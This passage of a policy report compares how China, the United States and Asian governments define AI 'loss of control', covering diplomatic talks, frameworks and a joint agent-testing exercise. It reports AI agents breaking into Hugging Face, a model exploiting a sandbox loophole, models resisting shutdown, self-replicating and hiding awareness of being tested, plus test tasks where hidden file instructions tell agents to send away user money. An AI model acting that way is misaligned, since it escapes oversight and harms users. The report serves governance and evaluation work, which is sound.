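Xi said more about the subject in his Shanghai speech in July, where he asked for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The same sentence covered both malicious use and human control, so it does not make clear which measures were meant for which risk. Early warning of a terrorist asking chemistry questions would need different tools from early warning of an AI agent copying itself. According to Thorbecke's Bloomberg column *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026), Xi later told Donald Trump that "AI must be kept under human control".

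China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025 to pursue these aims. That September, Geopolitechs expected the organisation to represent China and its allies internationally while the CAC concentrated on domestic rules. It also expected the organisation to replace the China AI Safety and Development Association as the country's main body for AI safety governance. The association, which Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) describe in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, is China's counterpart to AI safety institutes elsewhere.

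The change could affect how much attention goes to loss of control. The association's leaders include Andrew Yao, a computer scientist who has warned that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people", and Zeng Yi, who told the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction. An organisation of governments would have to satisfy its members, and many developing countries care more about access to AI than about deceptive models. The delegates in Geneva showed a similar preference in July 2026.

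### Framework 3.0 and the rules that followed

TC260 published the third edition, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), on 14 September 2026. It keeps the principle on preventing *shikong* and adds an appendix, longer than the other two combined, on managing the risks of AI agents. According to the preface, the new emphasis reflects AI's move from "answering questions" to "performing tasks".

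The preface also raises a concern close to Burnham's. It notes that AI models have begun to optimise and improve themselves, which accelerates their own progress. It therefore calls for "attention and vigilance" over whether the speed and direction of the technology will go beyond what humans can foresee and control. The word for control in this passage is *zhangkong* (掌控), which suggests having something firmly in hand. Here, people might lose control of the development of AI as a whole. The technology could move faster than anybody could follow even if a company were able to stop every model it owned.

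Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab has argued that China is further along in recursive self-improvement than many people in the West realise, partly because Chinese researchers use different terms for it. Thorbecke cites this as a sign of how little each side can see of what the other is building. Differences in terminology can hide risks as well as confuse negotiations. A Western analyst who searched Chinese papers only for a literal translation of "recursive self-improvement" would find the preface to Framework 3.0, which uses a close equivalent, but might miss the work of engineers who call it something else.

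Most of the standards that have followed are still guidance or drafts. Ten days after Framework 2.0 appeared, TC260 invited organisations to help write a formal standard on grading risks. In January 2026 it circulated a draft guide to the safe use of AI, *网络安全标准实践指南* (2026). The drafters included two of China's largest state banks, Huawei, Xiaomi and government data centres for health and education, which suggests that TC260 wants ordinary users of AI, as well as developers, to follow the guide. As of April 2026, China had no general AI law comparable to the EU's.

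China's binding rules on companies have mainly concerned politically sensitive content. Before a company can legally launch a model in China, it must file the model with the CAC and meet the regulator's standards. This gives the CAC a legal checkpoint before release, which British MPs are still asking for. The CAC already tests what models say about Taiwan, and it could in principle also test whether they evade shutdown. But a checkpoint at launch would not catch a model that escaped during development, which is also a weakness of the EU's Act.

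### Sincere concern or diplomacy

The timing of Framework 2.0 suggests that it was aimed mainly at Chinese readers. Sheehan and Singer note that the CAC released it during the national cybersecurity week, a week before the UN General Assembly met. China used the UN meetings to present a different initiative, on spreading AI through the economy. If the government had mainly wanted to impress foreigners with its concern about runaway AI, it would probably have presented the framework there instead.

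There is some evidence that the framework is also written for foreign readers. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024) lists consensus among governments as one of its aims, and every edition has an official English translation. Thorbecke thinks the English version of Framework 3.0 was clearly meant for Western readers. That may be right, but the first two editions were translated too, so the translation does not show that Beijing has become more interested in diplomacy.

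Chinese scientists were worried about the risk before such concern was diplomatically useful. In 2021 Gao Wen, who directs a major AI laboratory, co-authored a paper on the dangers of artificial general intelligence and the technical means of controlling it, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024). A doctoral student at the Central Party School, the Party's own academy, has also written about the risk. *从二阶防控到四阶规避* (Weng, 2025) uses an AI "Chernobyl accident" as a metaphor and proposes safety thresholds, worst-case planning and backup systems. A student's paper is not policy, but the school probably would not encourage work on a danger that the leadership considered a foreign invention.

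Brian Tse, who runs the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, makes a broader case for Chinese sincerity in *Chinese AI*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. The discussion covers China's mandatory testing before release, which is stricter than anything America requires, and safety standards that mention loss of control. The host adds that China refused to buy Nvidia's H20 chips, which seems strange for a country racing to build superintelligence regardless of the consequences. Neither the testing nor the refusal proves much, because Colville's work shows that much of the testing concerns politics, and a government trying to build up its own chip industry would also have reason to refuse the H20.

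The case for scepticism rests more on Beijing's actions than on its documents. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* argues that Beijing's safety language should be judged against unresolved failures, and that Chinese leaders see AI first as a way to raise the country's standing. In March 2026 the premier's annual work report mentioned AI agents for the first time, and local governments have since offered subsidies to companies that adopt them. Framework 3.0 itself calls promoting innovation the "first priority", in the same paragraph that gives development and safety equal weight.

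The Chinese government has also dismissed some American warnings as "fearmongering", and regards calls for a slowdown as an attempt to hold China back. A government can sincerely believe that AI might escape human control and also suspect that a pause would leave its rival permanently ahead. Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, wondered whether Chinese models were advanced enough to encounter the kind of risk Americans were debating, and said that developers might need to speed up in order to "feel the risks".

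Xu may not have to wait. Frontier Security, an American company, says that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, exploited a loophole in its isolated test environment during a cybersecurity test. A DeepSeek paper co-written by the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, warns that agents' behaviour can be "untrustworthy". When more of the examples are Chinese, Beijing will find it harder to describe the problem as American.

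Even well-placed observers struggle to tell what the leadership fears. Sheehan told *Technological trade-offs* that it is difficult to know whether Chinese elites worry about the technology itself or about public anxiety over it. In a state think tank's survey, the share of workers who feared that AI might replace them rose from 49% in 2024 to 59% in 2025. An official worried about unrest among taxi drivers could support "controllable" AI without having thought about a model that copies itself. Another state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control but gave it medium-to-low priority, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China.

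According to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), the prevailing view among policymakers is that AI is "powerful but governable". This fits the documents better than either extreme. Officials put *shikong* in the principles of two successive frameworks, which they would have had little reason to do if they thought the danger imaginary, but they also subsidised agents at the same time, so they probably didn't think it was imminent. So far, though, the concern has placed little burden on Chinese developers. The CAC would provide better evidence of how seriously Beijing takes the danger if it kept a commercially valuable Chinese model off the market for evading its operators, even though the model's answers on politically sensitive topics such as Taiwan met official requirements.

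## The United States and China: parallel glossaries and official talks

A group of American and Chinese experts has met regularly since 2019 to discuss AI and national security, including what each side means by the terms it uses. The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) in Beijing organise the meetings. The meetings are a Track II dialogue, so the participants do not speak for their governments. In the winter of 2025–26 each team published a definition of loss of control. The two governments resumed official talks on AI later in 2026 and agreed to warn each other of serious AI incidents, but they have not said publicly what would count as one.

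### Why there are two glossaries

The experts began by discussing weapons. The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation funded the meetings, which took place quietly in neutral countries, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. By early 2024 the teams had agreed that people, not AI systems, must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping endorsed much the same principle that November, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). The experts may have contributed to that endorsement, though nobody has shown that the presidents got the idea from them.

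In Munich in February 2024, the teams compared their first six terms, among them "autonomous weapons systems" and "human-machine interaction". They decided that each team would explain how its own government's agencies used a term, so that the other could see where the meanings differed. They chose this over looking for the "lowest common denominator of a shared definition".

One risk of a shared text is that the two governments define its terms differently. CFR's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* points out that this happened with "strategic stability," a phrase Xi and Donald Trump adopted in Beijing in May 2026. In the American glossary, the term has a narrow military meaning: neither side has a rational reason to use force first. Xi applies it to the whole relationship, including trade and Taiwan.

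The experts also had no authority to bind anyone. Brookings (2024) notes in its glossary that none of the definitions is official and that government policy will supersede them. This made it easier to publish a frank entry, but it also lets officials in either capital ignore both glossaries. Comparing the glossaries does not help an official much in deciding which definition to use.

### The two entries on loss of control

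Li Qiang, who directs the Military Law Institute at the China University of Political Science and Law, wrote the Chinese entry, dated 28 December 2025. Tsinghua CISS published it in Chinese and English. Li found no established Chinese definition of loss of control for AI, so he started from the dictionary and treated it as the opposite of control. In his definition, an AI system is out of control if it "fails to operate in accordance with human-intended objectives", or if people cannot exercise "effective oversight and intervention" over it.

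The American team added its entry on 20 January 2026. It defines loss of control as a context in which "humans are unable to direct or oversee an AI system", and gives misalignment, deception, self-improvement and self-replication as possible causes.

The second half of Li's definition is close to the American one. The first half is much broader, because it depends on what the system does rather than on what people can still do about it.

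Suppose a supermarket chain tells an AI agent to reduce food waste, and the agent stops ordering fresh fruit so that none can spoil. The manager notices the same morning and tells the agent to keep the shelves full, and it does. This is a loss of control under Li's definition, because the agent did not pursue the objective people had in mind, but not under the American definition, because the manager could oversee and direct the agent throughout.

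Li's wording is too broad for emergencies because it covers minor cases that would not justify waking an official in Washington. It is more useful in a laboratory, where it covers a system that pursues the wrong goal while people can still correct it. This behavior is an early warning, but the American definition would not count it until correction failed. It is harder to think of a case that only the American definition covers, since a system that people cannot direct will eventually do something they did not intend.

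Li also lists two kinds of loss of control. In the first, an agent strays from its set path with "unpredictable physical consequences". The second, which he took from Framework 2.0, is the spread of weapons knowledge. The American entry has nothing like the second kind, but the English phrase is also used in more than one sense. Elsewhere in the same glossary, an "out of control AI-powered military crisis" can result from a government deliberately using an AI weapon after losing track of which of its own actions will escalate the conflict, even if the weapon obeys orders.

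The American glossary has a separate entry for controllability, which it defines as the ability to understand, regulate and manage how a system makes decisions and what it produces. Nobody fully understands how a large model reaches its decisions, so such a model is not fully controllable in this sense. In American usage, it is still not out of control if people can direct and oversee it. Li's method has no category between the two, because it counts anything short of control as a loss of control.

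Translation can also cause misunderstandings. In the English version of Li's entry, developers "will be required to conduct regular testing" for a potential loss of control. The Chinese sentence has no word for "required" and only describes developers testing regularly. An American who relied on the English could come to a meeting believing that China had already announced a legal duty to test.

### Overall control and effective control

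Li suggests borrowing two tests from international law that courts have used to decide how much control a government has over an armed group. In 1986 the International Court of Justice applied the stricter test, effective control, to the contra rebels in Nicaragua. The United States had armed and trained them, but the court did not hold it responsible for their abuses because the evidence did not show that it controlled the particular operations. In 1999 the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied the looser test, overall control, to Bosnian Serb forces that Belgrade supported.

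In Li's summary, a government has overall control if it helps to organise, coordinate or plan an armed group's military actions, as well as financing, training or equipping the group. Effective control requires proof that the government gave direct orders for the acts in question. He proposes applying both tests by analogy, with "the AI system" in place of the armed group.

The tests of overall control and effective control give different answers for the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had trained the agents, equipped them and set them the task they were working on, which looks very much like overall control, so by that test they were under control during the break-in. However, nobody at OpenAI had ordered the break-in, so they were not under effective control. Effective control, the stricter test, gives the more sensible answer here.

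This test works badly for ordinary tasks. A traveller asks an AI agent to arrange a trip to Osaka, and the agent chooses the airline, picks a seat and pays. By this test, she lacked effective control because she didn't directly order any of these acts, even though the agent did exactly what she hoped. Because people use agents to avoid ordering each step, a regulator who adopted the test would find nearly every agent out of control.

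The comparison is also weak on training. Training a militia counts as evidence that a government controls it. Developers shape an AI model far more thoroughly than any army shapes its recruits, but training can also introduce misalignment.

The two tests are also meant to decide who is responsible for past harm, whereas an engineer needs to know whether she can stop a system now. If a militia carries out a massacre on its sponsor's orders and then deserts, the sponsor is still responsible, even though it no longer controls the militia. Li's analogy therefore seems more useful for liability than for defining loss of control. A developer with overall control of an agent could not excuse itself by saying it never ordered the particular act.

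### Two ways of describing the danger

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. According to aisafetychina's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, the Chinese foreign ministry announced afterwards that he and Xi had agreed to start an official dialogue on AI, which would end a two-year gap since a meeting in Geneva in May 2024. The announcement gave no agenda. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, expected talks within four to eight weeks, but they took four months to begin.

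Bessent said the talks would aim to stop powerful AI models from spreading to "non-state actors", such as terrorists and criminal gangs. Governments have long talked about nuclear material in a similar way, focusing mainly on who has it. This aim covers a gang that steals a model, but not obviously OpenAI's agents, which were in the hands of the company that made them.

On this point the two governments are closer than their vocabularies suggest. A terrorist who learns from a chatbot how to make a nerve agent is an example of both Bessent's problem and Li's second kind of *shikong*. The governments could cooperate on such misuse without settling what happens when a company's own AI agent stops obeying. Before the summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had spoken more generally of the need to "check brakes before setting off", which could include both misuse and disobedient agents.

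Around the time of the G20 meetings in North Carolina, a post from the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV proposed two principles for the talks, and observers widely took it as a statement of China's conditions, according to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). First, the two sides should distinguish "a genuine security threat" from "merely technological competition". Second, the United States should prove that any rules apply equally to its own companies, and the post singled out Anthropic.

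The first principle reflects Beijing's suspicion that US restrictions on selling advanced chips to China are an attempt to hold Chinese companies back. Washington gives national security as the reason for them. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, writing at the time of the May summit, was open to exchanging incident reports and test methods, but thought China would reject frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US". She also did not want AI security to become an excuse for restricting open-source models or scientific exchange.

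The distinction is hard to apply, though, because the same model can be both a threat and a competitor. If a Chinese model that anyone can download is very good at finding flaws in banking software, and Washington persuades Beijing to have it withdrawn, criminals lose a tool and American companies lose a cheap rival. An American official could sincerely want the first result and also welcome the second. Bessent himself argued in November that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks was for American laboratories to keep their lead, which is close to the mixture that CCTV had complained about.

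The second principle is easier to answer. The Center for American Progress, which has criticised the Trump administration's secrecy about its AI rules, found that those rules already burden American companies more than Chinese ones. The government had used export controls to take two Anthropic models off the market for weeks. It had exempted Chinese models with downloadable weights from its unpublished framework for frontier AI. State attorneys general were investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, and an Illinois law will require independent audits of frontier AI from 2028.

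The Center wanted the two governments to agree on a narrow definition of "genuine security threat" and to discuss slowing AI development when one arose. But Bessent said on 8 September that "we can't pause" because "the Chinese won't pause". Beijing was also dismissing calls for a slowdown, so each government could cite the other as its reason for continuing.

### The September agreement on alerts

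Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September. Before the meeting, he told Curi and Caputo that he was willing to discuss "shared risks" and both open-weight and closed-weight models (*U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*, 2026). Afterwards, he announced that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. The Chinese account gave no details beyond stating that the two men had discussed issues "relating to AI" (Sedensky, *Bessent*, 2026). The talks left out chip export controls (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). This kept the meeting on safety but did not address Beijing's main grievance.

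The presidents met at the White House four days later. Xi repeated that AI development must be "always under human control". Trump had written on social media that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", which The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) took as a sign that he still opposed guardrails. The two presidents nevertheless agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November, and to open a channel for communicating about incidents. Both governments confirmed the channel and agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

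The two governments used different terms for the subject of the agreement. The White House called it a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" with a channel for "SI incidents", and said the presidents had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Trump prefers the term because "artificial" makes the intelligence sound "fake", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported the same agreement using only "artificial intelligence".

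The choice of the word "superintelligence" could affect which incidents are reported. Researchers usually reserve it for a system far more capable than people at almost everything. If officials read "SI incidents" in that sense, the channel would carry no messages until such a system existed. If they follow Trump and use it for AI in general, a legal citation invented by an AI system might count as an incident. The White House fact sheet does not define an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Berkowitz (2026) wrote in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what notice each side would owe the other. By mid-November the governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but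 Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

The channel could still be useful without a definition. Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, has warned that governments may increasingly mistake an AI system's failure for a hostile act. If an agent from a laboratory in Hangzhou copied itself onto computers that run water pumps in Ohio and the pumps stopped, American officials would probably suspect an attack. If Beijing quickly told them that the agent was Chinese but that nobody had ordered its actions, that could prevent retaliation. In the terms Li borrows, Beijing would be denying effective control, while leaving open whether a Chinese company had overall control and should pay for the damage.

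It is much less clear when Beijing would have to send the message. The laboratory might discover on Monday that the agent had escaped, and the pumps might fail on Thursday. At first the escape would look like an embarrassing laboratory accident, and reporting it would reveal to a rival how capable the agent was. Under Bessent's criterion, that an incident could affect national security, an optimistic official could wait until Thursday. A rule requiring a message whenever a developer could not account for every copy of an agent would oblige Beijing to report the escape on Monday, but neither government has publicly proposed one.

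American officials also wanted to limit where the dialogue might lead. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejected "a globalist scheme of control", by which he meant control by international institutions. His position leaves room for the two countries to agree on a list of incidents, but makes it harder to imagine a list that other countries could join.

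### Shenzhen and the promise about military decisions

Bessent was more ambitious before the third meeting, held in Shenzhen on 19 November. He said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and "for keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange could do more to produce a common definition than another statement of principle, because testers have to write down what they are measuring.

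The two governments were less cooperative in the days before the meeting. The United States signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine countries, and on 16 November it further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centres. The same day, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman objected to "closed and exclusive" circles in AI, according to China News Service.

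It is uncertain how much the presidents agreed on in Shenzhen. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they settled on "minimum guardrails", and that Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without going into a specific definition. BigGo Finance is a weak source for a diplomatic agreement, and the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not contain the phrase "minimum guardrails". In that account, Xi says that the two countries should communicate more to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. The account does not mention the exchange on testing that Bessent had expected.

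Bessent announced the most specific result on television the next day. He said the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua's account of the meeting does not mention this either. China may well have agreed, since the promise fits what Xi has said about human control, but the details come only from the American side.

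Bessent also gave two versions of the promise. The first covers "any" military decision, which would include a drone's choice between two trucks. The second says that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", so a commander could approve an operation and then let software choose every target. More than a week later, neither government had explained how the arrangement would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

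The 2024 understanding was narrower but much clearer, because everyone knows what it means to use a nuclear weapon. Sun Chenghao, a fellow at CISS, had suggested extending it to other strategic weapons and letting Track II experts work out which ones. The Brookings glossary could help define "involved". Its definition of meaningful human control requires operators to make informed, conscious decisions, know enough to judge whether an attack is lawful, and be properly trained on a tested weapon. An officer who approves 300 targets in an hour is involved but would struggle to meet the first two conditions.

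Even a precise version of the promise would cover only what commanders may delegate. If an AI agent escaped from a military laboratory, the two armies would still need to know how to stop it and whom to call.

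## Singapore, Japan and South Korea: control as a matter of testing

Before the Shenzhen meeting, Scott Bessent hoped that Washington and Beijing would exchange methods for testing advanced models. Singapore, Japan and South Korea already exchange such methods with each other and with seven partners, including the United States but not China. None of the three has a legal definition of loss of control. Their officials and researchers focus on parts of the risk that testers can observe, such as whether an agent obeys a stranger's instructions.

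### Singapore: control as monitoring

In April 2025 Singapore gathered more than 100 people from 11 countries to agree on what AI safety researchers should study. The meeting produced *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), and a second meeting in May 2026 led to a revised version, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). The contributors included Summer Yue and staff from the Japanese, South Korean and British institutes, Huawei and OpenAI. Singaporean officials helped steer and write the text, but it is expressly not a policy document, so its definition isn't Singapore's official one.

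The revised Consensus defines loss of control as advanced AI coming to operate outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". The International AI Safety Report had dropped similar wording five months earlier. The definition expressly includes passive loss of control. Bengio and colleagues add that people could also cause a loss of control by deliberately releasing highly autonomous agents. Some agents already earn cryptocurrency to keep themselves running, and some people fear that such agents could become "goal-oriented invasive species in cyberspace".

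The same document uses "control" on its own in a more modest sense, to mean monitoring a finished system and intervening where needed. For example, a bank exercises control when it monitors its payment agent and blocks a suspicious transfer. If the monitoring fails for an hour, the bank lacks control in this sense, but it has not suffered a loss of control as the Consensus defines it, because it can repair the monitor.

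Bengio and colleagues judged that AI was not yet capable enough to cause a loss of control, and called assessing the risk "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science". But they treated some of the behaviours that could contribute to it as a current engineering problem. Researchers have measured how well models replicate themselves and how often they resist shutdown. Models also find loopholes in tests and notice when they are being tested. Apollo Research concluded that its tests of one Claude model could not provide reliable evidence of alignment because the model so often said it was being tested. Bengio and colleagues met two months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so their judgement about capabilities may already be too reassuring.

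The government's own guidance is for organisations that use agents. Josephine Teo presented the framework in Davos on 22 January, according to the digital ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026). Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) lists the framework's four parts: limiting risks in advance, making people meaningfully accountable, adding technical controls, and helping users to act responsibly. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do (Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*). The government updated the framework on 20 May, the day after the scientists' second meeting ended (Digital Policy Alert's *Updated Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026)).

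A shop that uses an agent to handle refunds could follow this guidance by capping each refund at $200 and naming a manager responsible for mistakes. The shop could do this without deciding whether AI might one day escape human control.

### South Korea: a threshold without the phrase

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, the day Singapore launched its framework. It imposes safety duties on "high-performance" AI, which the accompanying decree identifies by training compute. According to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), the threshold is a cumulative 10^26 floating-point operations, ten times the EU's. The EU would presume that a model trained with 4 × 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, but the model would fall below the Korean threshold even if it could copy itself to other servers.

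The Act also has a category for "high-impact" AI, defined by what a system is used for. CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), includes energy supply, drinking water, nuclear facilities, hiring and loans among these uses. Operators must give people a way to supervise these systems and intervene. This is the Korean duty closest to the everyday meaning of control, and it can apply to a small model that ranks loan applicants.

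The Act does not appear to name loss of control. Official guidelines on the safety duties refer to "reasonably foreseeable risks", which companies must identify, reduce and monitor, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and ICT released artificial intelligence safety assurance guidelines* (2026). They also cover reporting incidents to people outside the company. The guidelines themselves are not binding, as Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* notes. A company could argue that an escape is not reasonably foreseeable, perhaps citing the Singapore Consensus, but that argument became harder to make after July 2026.

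South Korea's safety institute is more explicit. Its slides (Korea AISI, 2025) list loss of control, *tongje sangsil* (통제 상실), as a malfunction, alongside unreliability and bias, following the scheme of the International AI Safety Report. *A Comprehensive Review on AI Risks and Cases* (Noh, Yoo and colleagues), a Korean study, uses a different term, *jeeo bulga* (제어 불가), roughly "impossible to control", for a potential risk of future frontier models. The difference is partly one of timing, since a tester can look for malfunctions now but may see little reason to test today's models for a future danger. *Definition and Scope of AI Safety*, by Yoo, Noh and Cho, two of whom worked at the institute, called even the concept and scope of AI safety vague as a target for policy.

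*South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that Korean officials described the duties for frontier AI as a world first. South Korea may be the first country to impose such duties, but the EU's duties had applied since the previous August, although the Commission could not yet enforce them.

By contrast, the preface to the government's AI ethics principles of 21 August 2026 expresses concern that people will depend too much on AI and lose some of their autonomy, which is close to passive loss of control. It also mentions jobs, disinformation and fair payment for creative work. The challenges it describes do not include an AI system escaping its operators, although the Hugging Face break-in had happened only weeks earlier.

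### Japan: a guide that changes with the products

Japan's AI law, passed in May 2025, mainly promotes research and use. It contains principles and a request that companies cooperate with the government, but no fines. Its examples of harm are crime, leaks of personal data and copyright infringement, and it does not define loss of control.

The more detailed work is in voluntary guidance. Two ministries issued a new version of their AI guidelines for business in March 2026, and Japan's AI safety institute drew on it for a guide to evaluating AI safety for people who develop or provide AI systems. The institute revised the guide in March 2025 because more models could handle images, and again on 7 July 2026 because of agents. It said that people increasingly use AI that makes its own decisions and connects to outside systems, and that risks are emerging that conventional systems did not raise.

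The guide treats autonomy as a problem that testers have now. For a travel company's chatbot, a tester might check for false or offensive answers. If the company replaces the chatbot with an agent, the tester also has to check whether it cancels bookings without being asked. This approach lets officials add a new kind of system without first agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is. But a guide that changes after each new kind of product has spread will always be somewhat late, and a delay in addressing loss of control could be very harmful.

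### Nine participants test the same agents

The three countries' testers belong to an international network founded in November 2024, whose other members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and the United States. In February 2025, Singapore, Japan and Britain led a joint test of whether evaluation results change with the language used (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025). The next exercise tested AI agents, and members first published the results in July 2025 (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025). *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account. Every member except the United States is listed as a participant, although one part of the exercise used American code.

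Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The teams tested two agents on 156 tasks, written in English and translated into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu. The tools were simulated, so an agent could "send" money without any money moving. In some tasks, the user asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport. In others, the user's request was harmless, but a file or web page contained a hidden instruction to send away the user's money or data. In a third group, the request was vague or risky, for example because two possible recipients had the same name.

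Human reviewers judged how each agent behaved. The larger agent passed about 33% to 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and averaged 46%. The smaller agent, whose weights anyone can download, averaged 23%. In the previous exercise, which involved only conversation, the best results reached about 99%. The comparison is rough because the models and tasks were different, but the low scores suggest that models are harder to keep safe once they can act.

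However, the scores measure more than danger, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless request or could not use the tools on some of the harmless tasks. In English, about 30% of harmless tasks ended in this kind of technical failure. An agent that is bad at using tools could therefore score badly while posing little danger.

### How translation and scoring changed the results

Translation errors could change the task itself as well as its wording. For example, a team might translate a person's name in the task but leave it in English in the tool, so the agent would search for someone the tool could not find. Most teams began with machine translation and had people check it, but some of these errors remained.

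The Farsi results show how a pass rate alone can mislead a regulator. When an outsider had hidden a malicious instruction in a harmless task, both agents appeared safer in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team examined the runs and found that the agents had often tried to do the harmful thing but could not operate the tools. The team expects the agents to become less safe in Farsi as they improve.

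Scoring caused as much trouble. Two AI models also graded the agents, and they disagreed with the human reviewers on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the grader and the language. They disagreed most in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The AI graders were usually more lenient, except in Mandarin, where both were stricter. In some cases, an agent began a harmful task and then paused to ask a question. The human reviewers failed it for partly complying, but some AI graders passed it because it had not finished the task.

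People disagreed with each other too. The teams had to discuss whether it is always unsafe to unblock a website, and whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. The published account also gives the larger agent's English result as 57.1% in the Canadian chapter and 60% in the French one. With 156 tasks and a single run in each language, that gap is only four or five tasks.

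Britain led a second part, on hacking, with the EU's AI Office and Australia. Two more models attempted 119 puzzles, ten times each. The choice of puzzle set affected success far more than the wording of the prompt or the removal of a single tool. Doubling the amount of text a model could process produced almost no extra successes. In one puzzle the instructions gave the wrong file name, which caused four of the ten attempts to fail. If testers had used that puzzle to decide whether a model was too dangerous to release, the mistake could have made the model look safer than it was.

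### A network without "safety" in its name

In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the network's "evolving priorities" and the pace of AI development. The UK, which had renamed its own institute in February 2025, became the network's coordinator.

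The official explanation does not include a reason for dropping "safety" from the name. A likely reason is that members can agree on measurement more easily than on which dangers to stress. NIST, the American standards agency, writes in its account of the network about promoting innovation, reflecting American values and countering authoritarian influence. A government with those aims can easily belong to a measurement network. The new name also suits members who care most about reliable products. The disadvantage is that the name no longer indicates the purpose of the measurement.

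Members of the network met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first agreed guidance, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). It covers how to choose a benchmark, draw out a model's full ability and keep proper records. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) explains that the guidance deals with automated tests of language models. The network plans to cover agents next.

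Singapore's institute has written about how to test a whole AI system rather than just the model inside it. This matters for control because a test of the model alone could easily have missed the lapse in the surrounding software that caused Yue to lose her emails.

### What agreement on tests leaves out

The joint exercise is good evidence that governments can agree on how to test AI agents without sharing a definition of loss of control. The European Commission has a legal definition and South Korea's Act appears to have none, yet their testers used the same instructions to grade the same agents. They also published their mistakes, which helps improve later tests. Agreement was easier because the exercise was about methods and no company stood to lose sales over the results.

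Choosing fraud and leaks, which every government already opposes, also helped. If a user asks for a fake passport and the agent complies, that is misuse. The tasks with hidden instructions come closer to loss of control because the owner no longer directs the agent, although someone else does. The hacking puzzles tested an ability that an escaping system might need. The exercise was not designed to test whether an agent would resist shutdown, copy itself or deceive its overseers.

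An agent recognising that it is being tested is a more serious problem, because this affects the results of every other test. In at least seven cases in the English runs, an agent seemed aware that it was in a simulation. One agent invented an identity for a social security application, then advised using "such simulations" responsibly. The reviewers could spot this because the agent wrote it down. If a more capable agent noticed the simulation but did not mention it, the reviewers would probably record a pass.

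Tests of agents also reveal little about passive loss of control, which depends on the people who work with the agents. A laboratory can measure how often an agent proposes a bad payment, but not whether a clerk in Busan will still be reading the proposals after six months without an error. Government testers also cannot examine a model they do not have. Bengio and colleagues note that developers first use their most capable models internally, without outside oversight, and increasingly rely on AI to check the safety of other AI.

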